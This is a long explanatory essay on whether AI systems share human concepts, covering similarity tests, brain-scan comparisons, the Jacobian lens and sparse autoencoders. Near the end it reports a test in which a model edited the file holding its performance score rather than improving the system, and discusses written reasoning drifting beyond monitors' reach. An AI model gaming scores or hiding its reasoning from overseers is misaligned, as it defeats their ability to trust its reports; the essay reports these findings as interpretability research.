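They also trained the networks to match people better. First they adjusted a large image network, the teacher, until it predicted human answers on the 1,854 objects with 61.7% accuracy, close to the ceiling. Then they used the teacher to sort a much larger set of photographs into clusters and answer triplet questions about them. Finally, they trained other networks to reproduce the teacher's answers and its uncertainty about each one.

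| Comparison | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| At a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Before the extra training, the worst network did barely better than chance across broad categories. One network placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After the training, it placed lizards closer to other animals.

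Some networks' scores are higher than the agreement among people. The researchers counted the most popular human answer as correct. Individuals often give other answers, so a network that has learned to give the popular one will score higher than a typical person. It could do so without being more humanlike than people are, and without resembling any of Marti's groups.

The training also helped beyond the odd-one-out task. When the networks had to learn categories from a single example of each, their accuracy improved in 32 of 40 tests. They also became unsure about many of the same questions that people took longest to answer. Closer agreement with people about similarity therefore seems to have improved how well the networks could use their categories. This is some evidence that people and the networks share concepts in more than one of the senses described in the opening section.

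Two general-purpose systems, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better image networks before the extra training, but did clearly worse than the same networks after it. Newer image networks still seem to have trouble with broad categories. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that they generally agreed with people less on broad comparisons than on fine ones, and that the networks that agreed with people more on broad comparisons tended to have features that people found easier to understand.

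### Robins, penguins and compression

People also see some members of a category as more typical than others. A robin, for example, seems a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models reflect this. They collected 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic 1970s psychology experiments in which people had rated how typical each item was. They then compared these ratings with the embeddings of more than 40 models.

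The models recovered the categories fairly well. A program sorted the items into groups by their embeddings, and at each model's best layer, the groups' match with the human categories averaged about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models matched human judgments of typicality much less closely. If a model represents "robin" as more typical than "penguin", its embedding of "robin" should be closer to its embedding of "bird". For most models of the kind used in chatbots, the correlation between this closeness and human ratings was below 0.15. BERT, an older and much smaller model, reached 0.38.

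Shani and colleagues suggest that models compress information more aggressively than people do and lose nuance as a result. They score any way of sorting items *X* into groups *C* by

$$\mathcal L=I(X;C)+\beta\times\text{spread}$$

*I*(*X*;*C*) is the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about which item it is. For eight items in two groups of four, this is one bit, and for four pairs it is two. The spread is the average squared distance of items from the centre of their group, and β sets its weight in the total. Small groups have less spread but need more bits, so a low total means a good compromise between the two. The models' groups always had lower totals than the human categories. The researchers take this as a sign that human categories serve other purposes, such as flexible reasoning.

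However, this comparison favours the models. The researchers found the models' groups with k-means, a program that searches for groups with as little spread as possible, and measured spread by distances between embeddings. Human categories developed without such a search, so they would probably score worse even if people and models organised their knowledge similarly.

The typicality correlations above come from a model's input layer, where a word has the same embedding in every sentence. They were even lower at the layers that separated the categories best. Neither test measured how a model would answer if someone asked it whether robins are typical birds. The study also left out closed systems such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose embeddings the researchers couldn't access.

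### The answer depends on the question

Human judgements of similarity are much the same whichever reasonable method we use to collect them. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), an early comparison, suggested that this wasn't true of language models. Similarities based on which features a model attributed to things explained 89% of the variation in human similarity ratings, but the model's direct ratings of how similar pairs were explained only 51%.

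A system's answers can also differ from what we find inside it. For Qwen2-VL, a small model that processes images and text, Du and colleagues compared similarities based on its odd-one-out answers with similarities based on its activations, and found a correlation of only 0.38. The answers were closer to human judgements (0.70) than the activations were (0.42). The activations came from the part of the model that processes images, so later parts might have matched people better. But the gap is a reason for caution about results based on chatbots' answers. A system that has read a great deal about people might be able to predict what most of them would answer without grouping things that way in its own reasoning.

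### What brain scans add

Researchers can also compare AI systems with people's brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* reviews 25 recent brain-scanning studies, 22 of which used much the same method. Volunteers read, listen to or watch something in a scanner that tracks blood flow, and a model processes the same material. The researchers then fit a linear formula that predicts the activity at each point in the brain from the model's activations, and test it on material they didn't use to fit it. The model's "brain score" measures how accurate these predictions are.

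Brain scores are often well above chance, but they are weaker evidence of shared concepts than they may seem. The fitted formula can reweight whichever parts of the activations help it predict brain activity and ignore the rest. Suppose a model has one direction in its activations for whether a sentence mentions an animal, and thousands of others that have nothing to do with human thought. The formula could use the first to predict activity in a brain area that responds to animals, and the score wouldn't reflect how differently the model organised everything else.

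Du and colleagues found that fitting can change the results considerably. They measured how well each AI system's dimensions corresponded to brain activity, using the dimensions from human answers as the standard. When they compared patterns of similarity directly, ChatGPT-3.5 reached about 60% of the human level and Gemini about 85%. When they fitted a formula instead, ChatGPT-3.5 reached 90% and Gemini nearly matched the human level.

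A prediction can also succeed for reasons unrelated to concepts. For example, a model's activations might predict brain activity because both reflect how long or how rare each word is. Some studies in the review tested for this. Merlin and Toneva found that a match between model and brain remained in language areas after they accounted for information about individual words and for the model's success at predicting the next word. The match therefore seems to involve more than these factors, though it could still reflect something other than a shared concept.

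The review concludes that larger models generally match brains better. But larger models also have longer lists of activations, which give the formula more inputs. When Lin and colleagues controlled for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Another study in the review, by Hosseini and colleagues, found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly as many as a child might encounter, matched brains nearly as well as models trained on billions.

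### Do more capable systems become more human-like?

In an early study, *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found that an image network's size and architecture had essentially no effect on how well it matched human similarity judgements. Its training data and objective mattered much more. The networks represented food and animals well, but not concepts such as "royal" or those related to sport.

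Studies of reading found an actual decline. People tend to read a word more slowly when it is harder to predict, and researchers measure this difficulty by surprisal:

$$\text{surprisal}=-\log_2 P(\text{word}\mid\text{the words before it})$$

A word's surprisal rises as its probability falls, from one bit at a probability of 1/2 to three bits at 1/8. According to *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026), Oh and Schuler found in 2023 that surprisal from language models matched reading times better as training increased to about 2 billion words. With more training it matched them less and less well, because the models had become too good at predicting rare words. If a large model gives the name of an unusual drug a probability of 1/2, the low surprisal will underestimate how long most readers pause there.

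Later work has mostly upheld this finding. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) rejected one possible explanation, that large models had already seen the test passages during training. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) found that larger models also predict brain scans less well. The 2026 paper on reading found that the best predictors behaved like n-gram models, which predict each word from only the few words before it. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) suggests that the effect of model size may depend on the kind of text.

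Broader tests of behaviour give different results. *CogGym* (2026) compared many models with people on psychology experiments that used text, images and video. Among models with published weights, larger ones matched human answers better, and the correlation between size and fit was 0.81 for text and video and 0.73 for images. But in 94% of the experiments, the models matched people less closely than two halves of the human participants matched each other. On video, the best model explained 43% of the variation in human answers, while other people's answers explained 92%.

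On tasks with correct answers, we can also ask whether a system makes the same mistakes as people. Researchers measure this with error consistency:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is how often two observers are both right or both wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is how often this would happen by chance given their accuracy. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would match on 68% of questions by chance. If they actually match on 84%, κ is 0.5.

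*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) used this measure to test 45 models on how people group shapes and colours in a picture. 34 models were more accurate than the human participants, but the mistakes made by 30 of them had less in common with people's mistakes than different people's mistakes had with each other. The other four, all closed systems and led by Claude Opus 4.6, were about as consistent with people as people were with each other, so a model can be more accurate than people and still make similar mistakes.

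These results conflict less than they seem to. When a task has a correct answer, as predicting the next word does, a system that outperforms people must avoid some of their mistakes. Picking the odd one out among a suit, a flamingo and a car has no correct answer apart from what people would say, so greater capability shouldn't move a system away from human answers and may make it better at giving them. If this is right, systems should match people most closely on tasks where human judgement sets the standard, and differ most on tasks where they outperform people.

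Even where there is no obvious penalty for being human-like, larger networks aren't always more human-like. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) found that larger image generators tended to be closer to people's judgements of how natural a picture looks. For networks that only analyse images, size made almost no difference on a test involving lighting (a correlation of −0.11). In *More Accurate, Less Human*, networks that learned from images paired with text were the most human-like at grouping by meaning and shape, while those that learned from images alone were the most human-like at grouping by colour. What a network learns to do seems to affect which human groupings it shares at least as much as its size does.

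## Which differences in architecture and training stand in the way?

People and AI systems learn from different material and have very different designs. Either difference could leave a system without a concept that people have, or give it one that people lack. The remedy depends on which difference caused the gap. A system that has never seen a flower might learn about flowers from pictures, but more data won't change how many steps of computation it can do before it has to write something down.

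### Concepts without a body

A language model can read thousands of descriptions of flowers without ever smelling one. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They had four models rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales, following the same instructions as people who had already rated them. They then compared how well each model agreed with individual people with how well people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

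| Kind of scale | Example | GPT-4 | Gemini | GPT-3.5 | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not directly about the senses or body (7 scales) | How exciting or calming is it? | 7 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Senses (6 scales) | How much do you experience it by smelling? | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement (5 scales) | How much do you experience it through actions of the hand or arm? | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the four models, all now old, GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from both images and text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales closely related to sight. How closely a scale relates to sight explained about 70% of the variation in improvement between scales for this pair, but only 26% for Gemini and PaLM. The models in each pair also differ in other ways, and the companies have published little about how they trained them, so training on images may not explain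 all of the improvement.

Lacking a sense doesn't necessarily prevent someone from learning the concepts tied to it. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with limited vision understood colours much as sighted people do. But those people could still touch, move and feel, so we can't infer from their success how much a system without a body could learn from language.

People's ratings can serve as training data. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to predict how people rate words on 11 scales for the senses and movement. Training raised the correlation between the model and people on which words are similar, judging by their ratings, from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the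 senses, but training on them also improved the match for movement, from 0.11 to 0.35.

The model had therefore learned more than a list of answers. But when Wu and colleagues presented the sensory ratings as question-and-answer exercises, the model did not improve at the rating task on 5 of the 11 scales. Someone who knows what shouting is like can use that knowledge however a question is phrased, but the model seems to have learned something narrower, closer to how people fill in a rating form.

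*The Grounding Gap* (2026) found a similar contrast in 21 newer models. When people list the properties of an abstract concept, they often mention feelings, social situations and bodily experience. The models' lists consistently differed from people's by a wide margin, though the gap was much smaller when the models only had to give ratings. The researchers found features inside Google's Gemma models that relate to these kinds of experience. So a model may have the information without using it as people do, and training could probably narrow that part of the gap. It is less clear whether training on people's reports of an experience can replace having it.

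### Cues that people cannot perceive

Training pushes a network to use any pattern that reduces its errors, whether or not people can see it. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues described image features that help a network predict the right label but are imperceptible to people. For example, a classifier might separate cats from dogs partly by a very faint texture. If a photograph of a cat contained the dog texture, the classifier might label it "dog", and nobody looking at the photograph could see why.

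More data of the same kind wouldn't remove this obstacle, because a cue that predicts the label stays useful however many examples the network sees. Developers would need examples in which the cue points to the wrong label. They could also train the network directly to match human judgements, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did with the odd-one-out task.

Cues that are unfamiliar to people can still lead an AI model to a familiar concept. *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarizes research by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. When Claude read the raw letters of a protein sequence, the researchers found the protein's biological function among the words they could read from its activations. Most people would see only a string of letters, but biologists already have a name for the function.

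### The Jacobian lens

The method behind that example comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They wanted to separate what a language model can put into words from the rest of its processing. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Such a model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position it computes an activation at every layer. After the last layer, it multiplies the activation by a fixed grid of numbers, *W*<sub>U</sub>, to score every possible next token. You can't simply apply the same grid halfway through, because the remaining layers would still have changed the activation. The Jacobian lens estimates what those layers would do on average:

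$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here *h*<sub>ℓ,t</sub> is the activation at layer ℓ and position *t*, and *h*<sub>final,t′</sub> is the activation after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of how much a small change in each number in the earlier activation changes each number in the final one. The 𝔼 is the average over positions and 1,000 samples of text.

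Averaging matters because an activation can affect a word for reasons specific to one text. Suppose that nudging the activation in some direction changes the score for "spider" by 3, 1 and 2 in three texts, and the score for "web" by 4, −4 and 0. The average effect is 2 for "spider" and 0 for "web", so the lens connects the direction with "spider".

To read an activation, the researchers apply the average effect and then the model's own final step:

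$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The "norm" step rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high just before the model gave that answer.

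Each token has its own direction at each layer. In the middle layers, about 25 of these directions are typically active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activation that these active directions make up. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

### Swapping and suppressing words

A word might show up in the lens without affecting what the model does. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues replaced one word's direction in the activations with another's. In one prompt, they asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the J-space, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained it. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

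They then gave the model a passage in Spanish with various tasks, and swapped "Spanish" for "French".

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Notice a French sentence inserted in the passage | Yes | Yes |

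The model therefore used the passage's language in at least two ways. It needed the J-space to name the language or reason about it, but not to write in it.

These swaps alone don't show that the J-space has a special role, since swapping other parts of the activations might have worked just as well. For 90 questions with an unspoken step, the researchers used a separate method to find the model's representation of that step, then split it into a J-space part and the rest. The J-space part was much smaller, but swapping it changed the answer as expected 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Swapping the rest worked only 6% of the time when the researchers also kept that swap from affecting the J-space in later layers.

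They also suppressed the ten most active J-space directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. The strongest version reduced accuracy on questions with an unspoken step almost to zero. It also made the model's summaries, translations and sonnets worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. It had almost no effect on performance on multiple-choice questions or on judging whether a text was positive or negative.

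Many of the comparisons in the previous section relied on odd-one-out questions, which a model could answer well without involving the concepts it uses for several steps of reasoning. Agreement about similarity may therefore be poor evidence that a system can reason with a concept as people do.

The swaps didn't always work. In one set of 192 tests, the researchers replaced a country, month, animal or number with another and asked for a related fact. Only 76 answers changed as expected, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Number swaps failed especially often. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation of them may not line up with the directions for number words. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which collects invited responses by Dehaene, Naccache and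 colleagues, includes an independent replication of some of the findings by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, using a model with published weights.

### What lies outside the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues found that the features outside the J-space, which account for the other 90% of the variation, mostly concern grammar and bookkeeping. These features do not necessarily represent alien concepts. For example, a model that writes text in lines of fixed width keeps track of how many characters it has used. People understand this concept, even though they rarely count characters as they read.

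The same information can also enter the J-space when a task requires it. While the model was continuing a passage, no character counts appeared there, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't affect where the model ended the line. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, the counts appeared, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

A more serious problem is that the lens can find only concepts that have names. It has one direction per token, so the concept "prompt injection" (a hidden attempt to manipulate a model through the text it reads) shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. A concept with no name might appear as several loosely related words, or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues have extended the method to phrases, but it can still find only phrases that already exist. The familiar words in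 the J-space are therefore weak evidence against alien concepts, because this method would miss them.

The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate to each other. If it lists "spider", "legs" and "eight", a reader can't tell from the list alone what has eight of what. Sometimes the top words make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether these lists reflect noise, concepts without a one-token name, or meaningful content they haven't recognised.

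Training can change what the J-space contains. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect in writing on its principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to. They then tested it, without any interruption, on records of tasks in which an AI agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. The average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale of 0 to 1. Words such as "ethical" and "truth" had become more active in the J-space, and suppressing such words raised the score to 0.22. So the architecture doesn't fix which concepts a model reasons with in the J-space, and developers may be able to add some that matter to people.

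### How far the brain is similar

People can't describe most of their mental processing either. You can say why you chose a restaurant, but not how you kept your balance on the way there. According to global workspace theory, many specialised systems work in parallel in the brain, and we become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that they can all access. Gurnee and colleagues designed their experiments around this theory, which is influential but not universally accepted. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

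In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, see several real similarities between the J-space and a global workspace. The J-space holds a small selection of what the model represents, many parts of the network can read it, and deliberate reasoning depends on it while routine processing doesn't. They also list reportability, but the lens was built to find reportable representations, so that similarity was largely guaranteed.

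Self-knowledge may even fail in similar ways in people and language models. People often give sincere but false explanations of their own choices, and Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work in which a language model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them.

Dehaene and Naccache are less sure about other features of the brain's workspace. When a faint stimulus becomes conscious, brain activity jumps suddenly from a weak response to a strong, widespread one, which they call ignition. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar by feeding the model blends of two country names. In the early layers, the activations changed gradually with the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they settled sharply on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache find this promising but think that ignition "remains to be fully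 demonstrated".

Human working memory is usually thought to hold three or four items, far fewer than the 25 or so active directions in the J-space. But many of those directions relate to the same idea. After reading only the word "shark", the model also had "whale", "fish" and "ocean" active. When it read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at a time across all the middle layers, and one or two at any single layer.

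The physical arrangement differs more clearly. The theory predicts that the brain has special workspace neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space shares its neurons with everything else the network represents. Dehaene and Naccache consider this difference unimportant to whether a machine could be conscious. They think it matters more that Claude has no body that can signal pleasure or pain and no lasting memories of its own past.

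### Limits that come from the design

Circuits in the brain feed back into themselves, so a person can work on a problem silently for as long as it takes. A standard language model sends each token through a fixed series of layers once, though it can do some steps in sequence along the way. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 rose to the top of the lens's list at successively later layers. But if a problem needs more steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Training on more data can't add layers, though it might help the model use them better.

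Memory also works differently in people and language models. A model can look back at its internal representations of anything earlier in the text, while people start to lose the contents of working memory within seconds. People may therefore need concepts that pack a lot of detail into a short summary, whereas a model can go back to the details. This could lead them to prefer different concepts even if they learned from the same experiences, but the J-space experiments don't test this.

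Dehaene and Naccache note that a conversation leaves no lasting change in a language model's connections. If you explain a new concept to a colleague, she may still use it next month. The model can use your explanation for the rest of the conversation, but you will have to repeat it in the next one unless someone retrains the model or gives it notes.

Another difference is that the J-space consists of directions for words, whereas people can also think in images and imagined movements. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this may be because a language model can act only by producing words. If so, the difference may not be part of the architecture, and models that also generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace. But the lens detects only words, so it could have missed non-verbal content that is already there.

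### When written reasoning stops being readable

Because a model has to write down long chains of reasoning, people can read some of its thinking directly. Experiments that suppressed Claude's J-space support the idea that the model uses this text to reason. Without its J-space, Claude solved maths problems much more reliably when it could write out the steps than when it had to answer at once.

A model's written reasoning may not stay in ordinary language. Reinforcement learning may reward a model only for reaching the right answer, in which case its written reasoning only has to be useful to the model itself. A model that used private abbreviations, or familiar words with new meanings, would receive the same reward as one that used clear English, and more if it reached correct answers more often. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.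 One possible reason is that the reasoning drifted away from ordinary language. Another is that the model did more of its reasoning without writing it down.

This obstacle comes from what developers choose to reward, so they could try to avoid it by also rewarding readable reasoning. But a model might then learn to write convincing explanations that don't describe how it reached its answers.

The Jacobian lens can sometimes reveal what a model's text leaves out. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the file containing the score instead of improving the system. As it typed the false values, "manipulation" appeared in the J-space. But the lens would be less help if training had given a familiar word a meaning that people don't share, because the lens would still display that word.

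## Do interpretability tools find concepts that people recognise?

The Jacobian lens can find only concepts that have a word or phrase. Two older tools don't have that limit. Researchers use a probe to test for a concept they choose beforehand. A sparse autoencoder learns a list of features from a network's activations, and people then try to work out what each feature stands for.

### Looking for a chosen concept

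A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a network's activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model distinguishes sentences about the past from other sentences. They would:

1. Collect many sentences and mark the ones about the past.
2. Run each sentence through the model and record its activation **h** at one layer.
3. Adjust a list of weights **w** and a number *b* until the formula below gives high probabilities for the sentences about the past and low ones for the rest.
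4. Test the formula on new sentences.

$$P(\text{past}\mid\mathbf h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf h+b)}}$$

The weights define one direction in the activations. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations must contain information about whether a sentence concerns the past, in a form that is simple to read. Probes can also predict quantities. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which Gurnee and Tegmark used probes to recover information about place and time from a language model's activations.

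A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. The length of the shadows in a photograph carries information about the time of day, but the camera doesn't use it. The probe may also have learned something that only correlates with the concept, such as the ending "-ed" instead of the past tense. Researchers can check by changing the activation along the probe's direction and seeing whether the model's answers change to match. But a probe can't find a concept that nobody thought to look for, which is a serious limitation if machines' concepts differ from ours.

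### More concepts than neurons

Researchers could instead examine a network's neurons, the units that each compute one number, and see what each responds to. This often fails because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. It can do this by giving each concept a direction that involves many neurons. Here is an invented network with two neurons and three concepts:

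| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 | 0 |
| Chess | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| French | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If a text involves only one of these concepts, you can identify it from the two numbers together. Neither number is very informative alone, because a value of −0.5 in neuron 1 could come from chess or from French. If a text involved all three concepts equally, the values would cancel out and the network would lose the information. Superposition works because most concepts are absent from most texts.

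### Learning the list

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate concepts from such mixtures. It first turns an activation **x** into a much longer list **f**, which says how strongly each feature is present, and then uses **f** to rebuild the activation:

$$\mathbf f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf x+\mathbf b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf f+\mathbf b_{\text{dec}}$$

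The *W*s and **b**s are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and σ is a rule that sets negative values to zero. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the direction of one feature. In a common version, training makes the following total as small as possible:

$$\mathcal L=\lVert\mathbf x-\hat{\mathbf x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first part is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, weighted by λ. The directions have a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. Other versions, called TopK, keep only a set number of the strongest features.

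In the example above, an autoencoder with the right three features could rebuild the activation (−0.5, 0.87) from the chess feature alone. Training does not label this feature as being about chess. Researchers, or another language model, look at the texts in which the feature is strongest and write the label.

### Features that people recognise

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. They used a tool related to the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to trace how some features affect others. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and helped produce the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

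In a medical example, the researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and other symptoms, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. The description did not mention preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but the model's features for it became active, and the model suggested asking about disturbed vision. After the researchers suppressed those features, its top suggestion was loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem better than preeclampsia.

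Many features, especially in the middle layers, also responded to the same content in English, French and Chinese, so they detect more than particular words.

These experiments show that the model uses the features, which a probe alone wouldn't show. But Lindsey and colleagues chose examples that had worked. They estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

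### Why a label is not yet a shared concept

A feature's label, such as "Texas", summarises the examples that someone looked at. The feature may also respond to cases the label excludes, or fail to respond to cases it covers. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats a feature and a concept each as the set of inputs it applies to, so researchers can measure how much the two sets overlap. Some features may apply to a set of inputs that people have no name for.

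One of Claude's features responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in arithmetic problems and also in a bibliography, just before the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998. The feature therefore has a consistent meaning, but it applies far more widely than arithmetic problems would suggest.

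Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested whether features miss text they should respond to. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 passages that activated it, asked for 10 similar ones, and checked how many of the new passages also activated it. Of 1,347 features that had scored highly for interpretability, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor new passages don't explain the misses, because people who didn't know where each passage came from judged 79% of the missed passages to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for passages that did activate the feature.

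Only about 6% of these seemingly clear features missed at least half of the cases they should have covered, but the researchers had excluded nearly 80% of the features they sampled because they were too rare or didn't respond reliably to shortened passages. Longer lists of features also did worse on average. One known cause is absorption, in which a feature for mathematics doesn't activate on a passage about algebra because a more specific algebra feature is active. The penalty on active features encourages this, since it is smaller for one active feature than for two.

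A concept may also correspond to a group of features. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz et al., 2026) compared features from image networks with concepts that people had marked in pictures. Matching each concept to a group of features consistently worked better than matching it to a single feature. Eisenstat's theory of condensation allows for this kind of correspondence.

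Finally, a plausible label doesn't guarantee that the network learned anything. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random, untrained weights and still obtained features with sensible-looking labels. This may be because even an untrained network passes along information about which words it received. Researchers therefore need to compare a trained network with an untrained one, or show that changing the feature changes what the network does.

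### One network, many lists

If a network had a single true list of concepts, different sparse autoencoders should find it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random starting values. They paired up features from different autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the similarity between their directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

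For Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared between lists of 131,000 features each. For a much smaller model with shorter lists, 42% were shared. Across nine lists for the smaller model, about 35% of the features in a typical list appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another list responded to groups of letters inside longer words.

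The features also depend on the length of the list. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A short list might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square would need two of them. A longer list might have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square would need only one. The penalty favours the longer list, although the shorter one divides things up more simply.

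Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Longer lists also contained features that shorter ones lacked altogether, such as one for the phrase "make sure". The researchers conclude that a list of any length is unlikely to be both complete and made up only of basic parts.

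These findings undermine the hope of checking a model's safety by going through a complete list of its concepts, because it would be a mistake to treat any one list as the model's own set of concepts. The features could still be real. People have a concept of a blue square as well as concepts of blue and of squares, and we wouldn't expect two dictionaries to divide up a language in the same way.

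### Can better methods agree?

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and checked how often the same features recurred. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other autoencoders. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the model was small, the autoencoders had fewer features and the test for a match was looser. Many features appeared in nearly every autoencoder, and a smaller group appeared in almost none of the others.

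Removing the features that kept returning damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many of the unstable ones, which tended to respond to superficial patterns such as fragments of words. Taken together, the unstable features in each list covered much the same region of the activations, even though their individual directions differed from list to list.

Other researchers have tried to make the lists more consistent. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reached an agreement score of 0.80, where 1 is perfect, by carefully choosing the design and settings of their autoencoders. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replaced the autoencoder's quick estimate of which features are present with a separate search for the best combination for each activation. On artificial data with known features, their method recovered almost all of them, even in conditions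 where standard autoencoders failed badly. On real language and image networks, agreement between their lists was higher than the average for six other methods, by 17.6% for the directions of features and 35.9% for how strongly each feature was present.

Lists of features can agree with each other and still be wrong, and nobody knows the true features of a real network to check them against. Two features can also point in similar directions but have different effects on the network's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore proposes removing each of two matched features and comparing those effects. In an image network, more of the matched pairs passed this test in a late layer than in a middle one. It is still unknown whether a feature that passes would get the same name in both lists.

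### How a language model adds

Addition is a good test of whether interpretability tools can reveal an unfamiliar way of thinking, because we know the right answer and how people are taught to find it. To work out 36 + 59, a schoolchild adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

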